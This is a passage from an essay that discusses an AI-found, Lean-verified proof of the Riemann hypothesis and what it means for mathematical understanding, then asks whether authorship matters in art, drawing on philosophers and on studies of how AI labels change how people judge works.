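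|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C × √x × log x

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the estimate is off by about 38,000. If the hypothesis holds, the error never grows much faster than the square root of x.

Alpöge posted a four-page note and source code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof, but published no paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. The organisations behind Lean and its library of mathematics certified the proof the next day, and Rubinstein's own checks found no errors. Alpöge first said that a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later admitted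 that this was a joke and that the true figure was about 60,000.

So by 21 November mathematicians could be sure that the hypothesis was true, but hardly any of them could say why. The mathematicians Hadari and Koberda (2026) observe in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* that their colleagues could now publicly justify accepting the theorem. Explaining why the argument works, which of its ideas matter and where else they might lead was further mathematics that people still had to do.

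### Who was waiting for the answer?

A malaria vaccine would save lives whoever found it, but few people outside mathematics needed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, celebrates the result but concedes that it will probably not change many people's lives. Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, had made a stronger claim in *Knowledge Collapse*, a June essay for Boston Review. He wrote that computers had already confirmed the hypothesis so thoroughly that a proof would add nothing of commercial use.

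Mathematicians gained more. Over the past century they have proved hundreds of theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and on 20 November those theorems became unconditional. Yates points out that whole careers and doctoral theses rested on that assumption. Nobody has to understand the proof's 17 million lines to use the theorems, so in this respect the proof succeeds as completely as a cure that works.

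Machine-found answers can also give people new ideas. Quanta Magazine's *What Is Math For in the Age of AI?* (2026) records a discussion at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said there that within a week of the Erdős result, human mathematicians had used its techniques to settle the sum-product problem, which had seemed unrelated. Kontorovich hopes for a golden age of learning from machines. Jeremy Avigad, a logician at Carnegie Mellon University, is also hopeful, though he complains in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026) that the successes of theorem-proving systems have obscured a broader vision of what mathematicians could do with AI.

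The people who settled the sum-product problem had to follow the machine's argument first. People could do the same with some of OpenAI's October manuscripts, since Hadari and Koberda found sophisticated explanations and unexpected connections in many of them. Alpöge's code was much harder to learn from. The hopes for a golden age therefore depend on people's understanding, although the supply of new theorems does not.

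### Thurston's measure

The American geometer William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, made the best-known argument that mathematicians' real goal is understanding. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. He wrote that the measure of their success is "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly".

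One of Thurston's examples was the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring regions must have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with 1,200 hours of computing, and many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought that few of them doubted the theorem but that they still wanted to understand it. He compared them with people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and then discover that they didn't want a list.

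Early in his career, Thurston proved so many theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, that colleagues advised students to avoid the subject because he was using up its open problems. Graduate students stopped entering the field, although plenty of good questions remained. He came to think that he had been giving people answers when they wanted to learn his way of thinking. In his later work on three-dimensional geometry, he spent much more time explaining and proved fewer theorems himself as a result, and a large community grew up around the subject.

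By Thurston's measure, mathematics is an odd kind of result project. Its outcome is a state of people's minds, much as the outcome of medicine is a state of their bodies. But a surgeon can cure an unconscious patient, while a person has to work through a proof to understand it. Understanding also dies with the person who has it. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems the "residue" of mathematical work and understanding its product, which each person has to remake and cannot copy. A supply of proofs therefore can't complete the project, which fails if people stop learning mathematics. This makes it a participation project, though the participants don't have to discover the mathematics themselves.

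Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, would reject that last point. He thinks that writing up an argument yourself is an irreplaceable step in understanding it. He asks mathematicians whether they know better the papers they referee or the ones they wrote, and most would say the ones they wrote. Students, though, have always learned most of their mathematics by solving problems that other people had already solved. Weinreich's argument is a good reason for people to keep working out proofs, but they can do that without being the first to prove a result. Lederman also came to think that being first is unimportant.

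Thurston wrote about people, but Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, treats understanding as a set of abilities, such as seeing how to adapt a method to a new problem, that a student, a community or a neural network can have. If he is right, an AI system that used the ideas in the Riemann proof to prove the next theorem would understand them. If AI replaced humanity, mathematical understanding might then survive. But if AI only took over the work, its understanding of the proof would not help a student who was still baffled by it.

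### Is it a proof if nobody can follow it?

De Toffoli and Duede think proofs should by nature be shareable and intelligible, and give people insight. A mathematician who follows a proof has a reason to believe the theorem that does not depend on anyone else's word. In practice mathematicians routinely trust each other's results, but each of them can in principle check. De Toffoli and Duede think the flood of machine-checked proofs may lead the profession to adopt a new ideal of proof.

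They are right about what was missing in November, but their definition has an awkward consequence. If somebody explained the Riemann argument clearly next year, it would become a proof that day, even though none of its lines had changed and nobody had become surer of the theorem. It is simpler to accept that the hypothesis is proved and that proofs serve two purposes, to certify a theorem and to explain it.

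In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that could tell a mathematician whether any properly stated proposition was true. He argued that proofs carry methods, constructions and links to other problems, all of which a bare verdict lacks. *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) revives the example. The Lean code is much better than a verdict because it contains the methods. On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original, along with a longer one meant to be easier to read.

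### From a proof to a textbook

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, has described in detail what has to happen between a correct proof and understanding. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), he asks readers to suppose that AI will soon manage a reasonable share of research-level tasks. He was writing in August, and by the end of November there was evidence to support this assumption.

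Tao lists some of the goals that mathematicians have usually left unstated:

- solving problems
- developing theories and techniques
- understanding the world
- sustaining a community
- training the next generation and letting it guide the subject
- adding to a shared network of knowledge
- making things of lasting beauty

Finding answers and improving people's understanding used to go together. Someone solving a hard problem would invent a technique, other mathematicians would take it up, students would learn it, and textbooks would cover it. Mathematicians could therefore reward solving problems and expect understanding to follow.

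Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Tao expects AI to have this effect in mathematics for two reasons. Generative systems are designed to produce output that looks right, so they are good at scoring well on a measure without achieving what it stands for. AI companies also profit from achievements that they can count and advertise. If their only goal is to solve problems, they can solve hundreds without a single student learning a technique.

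He then tries to say what mathematicians want from problem-solving, and each attempt turns out to leave something out. He ends with five stages:

| Stage | What has to happen | The Riemann proof in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof generation | Somebody or something finds an argument | Done on 20 November |
| Verification | Somebody or something checks every step | Done on 21 November |
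| Exposition | A clear account tells mathematicians how the argument goes | Only a partial draft |
| Digestion and acceptance | Mathematicians absorb the ideas and use them | Barely begun |
| Canonicalization | The result takes its natural form in textbooks and teaching | Not begun |

A proof and its verification are results, which a machine can deliver outright. Exposition is mostly a result too, though Tao warns that a text can be too smooth. In papers that people write, readers can tell where the difficulty lies from an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark. As a student, Tao struggled through Jean Bourgain's papers, annotating one of them in frustration, and learned to think as Bourgain did.

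Acceptance needs a community by definition. It is less clear whether canonicalization does. Tao calls it the most valuable stage and the one least open to optimisation by AI, because mathematicians have to agree on the right proof, which is seldom the first one. But AI is already doing some of this work. According to Weinreich, after an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a century-old claim about polynomial maps, Tao posted a "digestion" of the counterexample on his blog and disclosed that it reported thoughts he had obtained from an AI. Weinreich compares a mathematician who does this to a novice who plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

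That is unfair to Tao, who understood what he was posting. But it does show that nobody should defend the later stages by saying machines can't do them. A machine might one day write the definitive textbook on the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians would still have to read it, argue about it and teach from it, because the aim of those stages is for them to understand the mathematics.

Tao proposes that mathematicians shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He considers a proof that no human can properly explain incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. Weinreich would go further and let anyone who demonstrates that level of understanding claim co-ownership of a result, even after publication. Either rule would move some of the prestige from finding proofs to understanding them, but it wouldn't reduce the backlog, which Tao calls "proof indigestion",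 because explaining four hundred families of problems would take a great many talks.

### Knowledge, understanding, making sense and figuring out

Hadari and Koberda divide mathematical activity differently. They distinguish four dimensions, which support one another and do not form a ladder:

- **Knowledge** is the body of results available to mathematicians, with the arguments for them.
- **Understanding** is a grasp of how ideas depend on each other, good enough to ask sensible questions about them.
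- **Making sense** is fitting whole bodies of knowledge into the wider subject, and changing the subject to accommodate them. After Lobachevsky and Bolyai discovered hyperbolic geometry, mathematicians had to revise what they meant by geometry.
- **Figuring out** is finding the concepts that make an inquiry possible at all. Robert Langlands did this in a seventeen-page handwritten letter to André Weil, and mathematicians are still working on the programme it started.

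They build on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who described a mathematical practice as a set of five components:

P = (L, S, R, Q, M)

Kitcher describes a mathematical practice by five components, which are its language (L), accepted statements (S), accepted ways of reasoning (R), the questions people consider important (Q), and their standards and aims (M). For him, progress is a change from one whole practice to another, and adding to S is only part of it. OpenAI's release added a great deal to S in one day. Hadari and Koberda add a sixth component, κ, for the capacities of the community, because checking the Riemann proof, which Lean did within a day, makes very different demands from extracting ideas that people can teach.

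Their scheme reserves none of the four dimensions for people, and they say they have found no area where only humans are competent. They propose creating communities of AI systems with different starting concepts to see whether they would all arrive at something like our idea of a function.

Hadari and Koberda then imagine the worst case for human mathematicians. In this future, where what they call a "solved axiom" holds, people can never contribute to the frontier of research, even with AI's help, or understand it, however patiently it is explained. Individuals might still enjoy mathematics, but Hadari and Koberda ask why institutions should keep it going.

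### What people owe to later mathematicians

They offer several answers and think the strongest is what they call intergenerational epistemic stewardship. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human flourishing is an end in itself, and includes developing and using the capacity for thought, imagination and judgment.
2. Taking part in intellectual life is an important part of flourishing, even for somebody who works out what others already know.
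3. People now alive have obligations to later people, including an obligation to preserve the conditions in which they can develop their capacities.
4. Preparing people to take part is like an apprenticeship, which each generation has to provide deliberately for the next.
5. So people now alive should not destroy the conditions that later people will need.

The first two premises belong to a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, and they resemble MacIntyre's claims about internal goods. Someone who thinks only pleasure and the absence of pain matter would reject them, but most people who have enjoyed learning something difficult would not. The claim about obligations to later people is widely accepted in cases such as climate change, where the living can do lasting harm, but a duty to pass on opportunities is more controversial. The claim about apprenticeship is plausible, although a good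 AI tutor might eventually do much of the teaching.

It is hard to derive a duty to pass on mathematics from these premises. People can owe later generations the conditions for a good life without owing them every activity that would be good for them. Educated Europeans once learned to compose Latin verse, which trained judgment and gave some great pleasure. Hardly anybody thinks their descendants were wronged when schools gave it up. Someone who wants an intellectual life can find one in history, law or linguistics. MacIntyre's later argument for practices has the same gap.

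One way to fill the gap is to argue that people can abandon a living tradition later but may be unable to revive a dead one. Hadari and Koberda add that nobody can assume AI systems would restore what people had let go. This is a good reason for caution, but mathematics survives unusually well in writing. Pierre de Fermat laid the foundations of modern number theory in the 1630s after reading an edition of Diophantus, who had lived some 1,400 years earlier. Europe had other mathematicians in Fermat's time, so the example suggests that a small surviving community with good books may be enough to revive a tradition.

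Mathematics is also cheap to keep open for people who may want it, because a mathematician needs little more than paper, a library, colleagues and time. This argument would be much weaker for experimental physics, which often needs expensive equipment such as accelerators.

Another of Hadari and Koberda's reasons applies to mathematics but not to Latin verse. They fear "epistemic domination", in which a community depends entirely on systems it can't question, replace or govern. If engineers rely on machine-made mathematics, somebody should be able to ask whether a theorem means what its users think it means. Rubinstein did this in November, when he explained why the statements in Alpöge's code express the Riemann hypothesis. But in the solved-axiom world nobody could question the most advanced mathematics, however many mathematicians the universities employed. This reason for keeping human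 mathematicians is strong now but would be weakest in the extreme case that Hadari and Koberda set out to answer.

So the argument supports only a duty not to close mathematics off and a reason to spend a moderate amount on keeping it open, which is less than its conclusion may suggest. It doesn't settle how many professors a government should pay, and it wouldn't show that anybody had done wrong if the posts stayed open and nobody applied.

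### Earning a living by playing

Harris is concerned with the posts. He quotes the Belgian mathematician Pierre Deligne, who chose his career when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing", and he regards mathematics as one of the few remaining forms of unalienated labour. He also calls it a gift economy, since a proof kept secret doesn't count as mathematics. His essay described a nightmare common among his colleagues, in which a million-line machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis marks the defeat of human understanding. Five months later a machine proof of the hypothesis appeared, 17 million lines long.

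Part of the gift economy survived, because Alpöge published the code and anyone with enough computing power can check it. Harris worries more about who owns the systems and why those owners are interested. He mentions an email his department received in January, offering $185 to $400 an hour to help train an AI model to read and summarise research. He sees this as the kind of alienated work that mathematicians had escaped.

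Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote two essays on the subject, *The End of Mathematics* in August and *A Beginning for Mathematics* in September. Hadari and Koberda credit him with observing that universities have used mathematical writing as a sign of both progress in mathematics and expertise in the author. Because of AI, a paper may now contain an important theorem without being evidence that its author understands anything. Hadari and Koberda borrow Walter Benjamin's word "aura" for what such a paper loses. As they present it, Litt's response is to cultivate people's understanding directly and worry less about saving the present system of publication.

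He is not confident that this will happen. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he attended a meeting of mathematicians at OpenAI's offices in August and saw a chance of a world where "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost". He also thinks that solving problems is only one part of mathematics (Li and Litt, 2026, *The Mathematician's Guide to AI*). The two beliefs are compatible, because if universities have been paying for solved problems, they may stop paying once solutions are cheap, and lose everything else that the salaries supported.

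In June, mathematicians and other scholars tried to prevent this with the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). It says that mathematics produces understanding, clarity and judgment as well as results, and that credit and responsibility should stay with people. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. Its 23 recommendations include disclosing the use of AI tools, crediting sources, supporting public laboratories and regulating the AI industry. It does not ask for a ban on AI, but one passage asks mathematicians to consider whether preserving their values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results".

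Arguing for delay would be monstrous with a malaria vaccine, but it is reasonable in number theory, because a theorem that arrives ten years late usually harms nobody. The case for delay weakens when a result benefits people outside mathematics, as some work on algorithms or fluid flow does, and the declaration's signatories include people in those fields.

Weinreich wants mathematicians to refuse to use AI altogether. He thinks they value solving problems more than having solutions. His evidence is that they invite colleagues to speak about their latest proofs, whether or not the results are important. He's probably right about many of them. But if mathematicians say they mainly want to enjoy solving problems, they will find it hard to explain why taxpayers should fund them when choirs and chess clubs mostly fund themselves.

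### Students and explanations

Much of this disagreement depends on things nobody yet knows, two of which can be observed: whether people come to understand the proofs that machines find, and whether students keep coming to study mathematics.

Some mathematicians have started trying to understand the proof. By 22 November Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide to it in the style of classical number theory, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The guide reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen numbered claims but leaves their full proofs to the Lean code. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. Tao's test would be a good way to judge progress. If, in a few years, people who had no part in finding the proof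 can explain all thirteen steps at a blackboard, the solved-axiom world is further off than it looked in November.

Failing to understand one proof would not show much. In 1997 four mathematicians reduced the four-colour proof to 633 cases, still too many to check by hand, and graph theory did not suffer. But if most of the important theorems in a subject had proofs like that, Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that students would leave the subject even if good questions remained.

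The signs on students are worse, though harder to interpret. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, had already stopped taking graduate students because he could not promise them a research career, and then announced that he was going to OpenAI to work on AI safety. Harris writes that American universities lost 200 doctoral places in mathematics this year to cuts. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, told the Quanta audience that hostility to learning had caused the cuts and that AI was a pretext. If he's right, a fall in the number of doctoral students is weak evidence about whether young people still want to learn mathematics. Better evidence would be how many apply, and how many keep studying it without an academic job at the end.

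Mathematicians have also organised. More than 100 of them launched the Association for Human Mathematics in September, and it had about 700 members within weeks. Some 8,000 people have endorsed a statement by Fields medallists about a "severe misalignment" between AI companies and their profession. Those numbers measure the feelings of people who are already mathematicians.

If students keep coming but the proofs stay opaque, people might do mathematics much as they play chess, at their own level and for its own sake. If the explanations become excellent and students stop coming, the theorems will remain true and available to anyone who needs them, but by Thurston's measure mathematics will have failed. Vakil illustrated the difference between answers and understanding with the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that AI systems now pass easily. He said that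 a model's first correct answer to a problem marks a milestone, while a student's matters because the student has learned how to think.

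## Artmaking: does it matter who made the work?

If a student and a machine prove a theorem by the same steps, they have produced the same proof, but it is less obvious that a painter and a machine could produce the same work of art. Suppose a woman in Aberdeen spends a month painting a harbour at dusk on a tablet, and a man in Lisbon asks an image model for a picture and gets one that matches hers pixel for pixel. Anything a viewer likes about how one picture looks is also true of the other. Such an exact coincidence will never happen, but pictures that give viewers no clue to who made them are now common.

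Some philosophers conclude that the two harbours are equally good, because they think a work of art is the object that people see or hear. Others think a work is partly what its maker did, so one harbour might be an achievement or a message while the other only looks like one. If only the object matters, art needs people to enjoy it but could do without human artists, unless making art is worth doing for its own sake.

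### A fake Vermeer

Denis Dutton's *Artistic Crimes* (1979) retells the story of Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter who wanted revenge on the critics who had dismissed him. He planned to forge a Vermeer, wait for the praise and then confess. He crushed his own lapis lazuli and used badger-hair brushes, so that no modern bristle in the paint would give him away. When a Rotterdam museum unveiled his *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus* in 1937, a leading authority called it "every inch a Vermeer". The money was so good that he kept quiet and painted more than a dozen fakes. One of them reached Hermann Göring, and van Meegeren confessed only after the war, when he was on trial for selling a national treasure to the enemy.

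The *Emmaus* looked the same after the confession as before it. Arthur Koestler and the philosopher Alfred Lessing argued that its aesthetic merit therefore hadn't changed either. Koestler thought that someone who pays a fortune for a drawing, but has no interest in a reproduction he cannot tell from it, is confused at best and a snob at worst.

Dutton answered with an imaginary recording. Smith is thrilled by a pianist's speed in Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes*, but loses his enthusiasm when Jones tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and engineers sped up the recording. The sounds have not changed, but Dutton thinks Smith is right to be disappointed, because he had been admiring how fast he thought the pianist could play.

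Dutton generalises from this that every work is the end product of a performance, in which somebody solved problems with the materials and conventions available. Italian painters of the fifteenth century had to give the Madonna a red robe and a blue cloak, which are hard to harmonise. Ghirlandaio shrank the cloak and toned it down with grey, while Filippino Lippi let it cover the robe completely. A viewer has to know the rule to see the pleasant colours as a solution. Dutton therefore thinks forgery is wrong because it is a "misrepresentation of achievement", and a mistake about the maker's name may matter much less. If some decent stanzas attributed to Keats turned out to be by Shelley, nobody would have to reconsider how good they are.

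On this account, the picture of Lisbon harbour is a forgery only if somebody passes it off as painted by hand. If it is labelled honestly, it represents a different achievement, perhaps that of the engineers who built the model. Dutton was ready to admire engineers, and imagined listeners one day praising a record company's "tempo-engineering". But he also reported the philosopher Kendall Walton's remark that making the Grand Canyon was hardly an achievement for God, if God is as powerful as he is supposed to be. Similarly, making a good harbour picture is hardly an achievement for a model that can produce ten thousand of them in a morning.

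Dutton says that people who ignore a work's origins attack the very idea of art, but Koestler could reply that he only ever wanted the pictures. Dutton himself grants that we can enjoy the shape of a piece of driftwood, although we can't admire it as we admire Schubert's setting of Goethe's "Erlkönig". So Dutton's argument shows that the maker matters to anyone who admires a work, but it doesn't apply to a lot of enjoyment.

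### The object or the doing

Two philosophers go further and include the maker's activity in the definition of a work. In *An Ontology of Art*, Currie (1989) argues that all works are action types, meaning kinds of action that can be performed more than once. Roughly, a work is the act of arriving at a certain picture or pattern of sounds by a certain route. The original canvas has no special status, since a perfect copy could be just as good an instance of the work. But the route is essential. A second painter who arrived at the harbour picture by the same steps would have made the Aberdeen woman's work again. The image model arrived at it by adjusting a vast number of settings to fit other people's pictures, so on Currie's view it made a different work that looks identical.

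In *Art as Performance* (2004), David Davies identifies the work with the particular performance that took place, and treats the canvas as what we look at to appreciate that performance. Stecker and Dilworth (2005) reviewed the book side by side in *David Davies, Art as Performance*, and neither was convinced. Dilworth objected that *Guernica* would still have been *Guernica* if Picasso had painted it a week later. On the usual view, though, an event at another time would have been a different event, so Davies has to suppose that there are special "doings" without fixed dates.

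Robert Stecker thought the redefinition unnecessary. We judge a sports car and a family car differently because their makers had different aims, but we are still judging the cars. A critic can likewise take Picasso's project into account and still be judging a painting.

Stecker's version is easier to believe, and it treats the two harbours much as Currie and Davies would. To judge the Aberdeen picture properly, we need to know what the painter was trying to do. There may have been no project behind the Lisbon picture beyond getting an image of a harbour at dusk. So the maker can matter even if the work is simply the object.

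### Finding out what one feels

The Oxford philosopher R. G. Collingwood argued in *The Principles of Art* (1938) that artists are trying to express emotion, in a special sense of "express". On his account, an artist at first feels disturbed but cannot say by what, and finds out by working on the poem or picture. The artist therefore cannot plan the result and then carry it out. That is possible in craft, which Collingwood describes in *The Meaning of Craft* as "the power to produce a preconceived result". A carpenter, for example, can draw a table before building it. Collingwood also denied that the artist is "a purveyor of drugs", and treated work designed to arouse a chosen feeling as craft.

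On this theory, the man in Lisbon ordered a craft object, because he knew what he wanted and got it. The model expressed something only if it had a feeling to clarify, and nobody knows whether it did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood’s Aesthetics* sets out several problems with the theory. The theory implies that a playwright cannot set out to write a tragedy, and it counts most of Shakespeare as amusement. Collingwood was probably wrong to reduce art to discovery. But many artists do describe making something as a way of finding out what they think or feel, and no finished picture can do that for them. He also gave the audience an active role. Viewers understand a picture by re-creating the maker's experience in their own imaginations, much as listeners understand speech, and artists learn their language by living among people who already use it.

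Walter Benjamin, the German critic, looked for the difference in the object itself. In his mid-1930s essay "The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction," he used "aura" for a unique object's presence in one place and its history there. Even the best copy of an altarpiece lacks it. A photograph never had it, since one negative yields any number of prints and it makes no sense to ask which is authentic. Benjamin saw gains as well as loss in this, because he thought reproduction had freed art from ritual and brought it to large audiences.

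The two harbour pictures do not differ in aura, because both are files and neither has an original. If aura is what people treasure, oil painters and stage musicians have something that image models do not threaten, but the woman with the tablet gave it up when she stopped using canvas.

### Ten thousand choices

In *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) argues against AI art by suggesting that art "results from making a lot of choices". A ten-thousand-word story takes something like ten thousand choices, conscious or unconscious. Someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred, and the program has to fill in the rest. It can average other writers' choices, which is bland, or imitate one writer, which is derivative. Chiang thinks that people accepted photography as an art when they saw how many choices a photographer makes, and that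 a text prompt leaves room for far fewer.

Wong (2024) replied to Chiang in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art* by listing artists who gave up choices. A famous Dada collage consists of strips of paper pasted where they fell. Salvador Dalí fired ink-filled bullets at lithographic stones, and Vera Molnar used simple algorithms to place her lines. Boucher, who paints and writes, reports that when his work is going well, he seems to stop feeling that he is choosing. Programmable Mutter's *Even if AI makes art, it may be bad for culture* quotes an angrier reply, which puts Chiang among the gatekeepers who objected to electric guitars and phone cameras.

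Boucher's experience is a weak objection to Chiang, who counts unconscious choices too. Wong's examples are a stronger one, because the Dadaist made very few choices and still made the collage. But he chose the procedure and chose to leave the strips where they lay, and those two decisions explain most of what is interesting about the collage. The number of choices matters less than whether somebody chose the things that make a work worth attention.

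This gives a usable test for people who work with models. A person is the maker of a work to the extent that its merits and faults depend on that person's decisions, including decisions to throw things away. If another user with the same tool and the same idea would have got something about as good, the person was closer to a customer. Giving exact instructions doesn't make a customer the maker. When the prior of a Florentine foundling hospital commissioned an altarpiece from Ghirlandaio in 1485, the contract even specified the price of the blue pigment, about four florins an ounce, but we don't consider the prior its painter.

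Chiang cites the film director Bennett Miller as someone who used an image generator and still deserves to be called an artist. Miller wrote detailed prompts, had the program DALL-E 2 revise its pictures repeatedly, and chose twenty of more than a hundred thousand for an exhibition. Someone else using the same program would have produced a different exhibition.

Jason Allen falls between Miller and the prior. He says he used at least 624 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The US Copyright Office refused to register it in 2023. In a January 2025 report, the Office said that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the result with current tools, although people can own the copyright in what they select, arrange or alter. But copyright law has its own purposes, and Allen may have a better claim by the test above than the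 Office allowed. If each prompt responded to something he noticed in the previous picture, he was finding out what he wanted by working, as Collingwood thought artists do.

So some artists already make art with AI. The reply is weaker as a forecast. Chiang points out that AI companies want to sell programs that need little effort, because few customers would spend months on one picture. Miller has said that he could not get comparable results from later versions of DALL-E. The better a model predicts what its user wants, the less of the work depends on the user. A songwriter might let software master a track, then arrange one, then write a second verse, saving an afternoon each time, and end up choosing songs from a list.

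Chiang also argues that a work of art is an act of communication, made new by who is saying it and at what moment in the audience's life. During the 2024 Olympics, Google ran and then withdrew an advertisement in which a father uses its Gemini model to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. Nobody expects a child's fan letter to be eloquent, and the athlete wants to hear from the girl. Chiang told an interviewer for TU Dresden to imagine a machine that makes a profoundly moving image at every press of a button, and doubted that anyone could react with rapture every time. That may be true, but people who walk past forty masterpieces in an afternoon also stop feeling much, so fatigue alone would explain it.

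### What people can tell, and what a label does

Several early experiments kept the work the same and changed what people believed about it. In 2023 Bellaiche and colleagues showed about 150 people a set of AI-made paintings, randomly labelling each one as made by a human or an AI. People rated the paintings with a human label higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. The same year, Horton and colleagues reported six experiments with 2,965 people, in which an AI label lowered ratings even when participants said they could not tell the work from a human's. In 2024 Porter and Machery mixed poems by writers such as Shakespeare and Dickinson with imitations by ChatGPT 3.5, an early model. Their 1,634 readers correctly judged whether a human had written a poem 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

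Outside the laboratory, pictures and songs usually come without a label saying who made them, and newer work looks at what people assume in that case. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of 11,123 people to an online test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in 2024. Participants judged whether each of 50 pictures, 24 by people and 26 from image generators, was made by a human or by AI. They were right about 60 per cent of the time. They judged human pictures to be human-made 63 per cent of the time and AI pictures to be human-made 42 per cent of the time.

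The participants also named a favourite. They judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6 per cent of the time, while other participants judged the same pictures human-made only 54.6 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues allowed for how often each person answered "human" and for how human each picture looked to everyone. A picture was still 22 percentage points more likely to seem human to the person who liked it best. The effect was about as large for AI pictures, which made up 56 per cent of the favourites. People who disliked AI art were not immune:

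| Opinion of AI art | Favourite was AI-made | Believed their AI-made favourite was human work |
|---|---|---|
| Most negative | 47% | 80% |
| Neutral | 55% | 69% |
| Most positive | 60% | 56% |

More than a third of the people with the lowest opinion of AI art had a favourite work that was made by AI, though they believed a person had made it.

Two explanations fit these results. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a human made it, or they may infer that a human must have made anything so moving. The test cannot tell these explanations apart, partly because participants chose a favourite after making all their guesses. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed data from 230 of Porter and Machery's readers, who had rated each poem before guessing its source. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, readers were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say that a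 human wrote it. So liking a work can go with believing that a human made it, even when people report the liking first.

The participants in the picture test were volunteers who read one blog, and the organiser had removed AI pictures with obvious faults such as garbled text or malformed hands. The generators dated from 2024, so people would probably do worse on pictures from today's.

Smaller studies are less informative. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) found almost equal average ratings for AI and human paintings, 3.3 and 3.2 out of 5, but it used only two of each. The AI painting clearly won one pair and the human painting won the other.

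*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) tested the effect of labels with a stricter design. Readers compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with versions by the AI model GPT-4, and saw either no labels, correct labels, or labels that swapped the authors. The bias towards writing labelled as human was 13.7 percentage points among 556 people and 34.3 points among 13 AI models that did the same task. Haverals suggests that the models learned this preference from people during training.

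Together, the newer results change the picture from 2023. People often like AI-made work best as long as they think a person made it, so they do not simply dislike what AI makes.

Koestler would call this snobbery on a large scale, since the label changed the ratings but not the work. Dutton would say that these people, like Smith, had lost the achievement they thought they were admiring. Both could be partly right. It seems like prejudice to find a painting's colours less beautiful because of an AI label, but it is reasonable to find the painting less profound after learning that nobody meant anything by it. In the study by Bellaiche and colleagues, the label affected judgments of both beauty and profundity.

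*Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, a 2025 review, raises the question of whether people would mark AI work down less if they knew how much time and effort had gone into it. If a further experiment found that viewers liked Miller's pictures more after hearing about the hundred thousand rejects, that would suggest that they care about what somebody did and have no special objection to the tool.

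### Works, exchange and making

The dispute is easier to settle if we separate three things people may want from the future of art: works to enjoy, an exchange between maker and audience, and the activity of making art. AI-run succession affects each differently.

| What people want | Takeover of the work | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Works to enjoy | Survives, probably with more to choose from | Lost, because nobody is left to enjoy them |
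| An exchange between maker and audience | Continues with older works and with people who still make art, if audiences can find them | Lost between people; AI systems might receive old works |
| Making art | Open to anyone who wants it, but with far less paid work | Lost |

Koestler is right about art as something to enjoy, since only the result matters there. Someone who wants a pleasant picture for the hall, or music to run to, loses nothing if a model supplies it. On this view, future art needs human beneficiaries but not human artists.

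An exchange needs people on both sides. A reader who feels that Emily Dickinson has put words to her own grief values the fact that Dickinson was a person who lived and died. The Aberdeen woman's harbour could be part of such an exchange if a viewer saw in it something she had noticed about the light. The person who loathes AI art and unknowingly loves an AI-made picture feels that there is an exchange, but nobody is on the other side. Scheffler's imagined drug has the same defect, because it would make people in an infertile world believe that humanity will go on when it won't.

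Undetected AI work can also damage real exchanges between artists and audiences. *Forgery and Aesthetic Understanding*, by the philosopher Sherri Irvin, argues that a hidden forgery does harm well beyond the fake itself. Dutton noticed an example in Van Meegeren's fake Vermeers. The later ones contained more and more of his own mannerisms, but each fake that the experts accepted made the next look more authentic, until they were accepting pictures that now look terrible. A listener with a few AI songs among her favourites might similarly come to hear a real singer's roughness as a fault. Or she might start to suspect every new song, including those by people who had something to tell her.

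The art of the past would still exist after a takeover, and it might be enough for a long time, since nobody alive has read all the good novels. But none of those novelists can write about being young in 2090, and anyone who wants to hear from the people of that time will need some of them to write.

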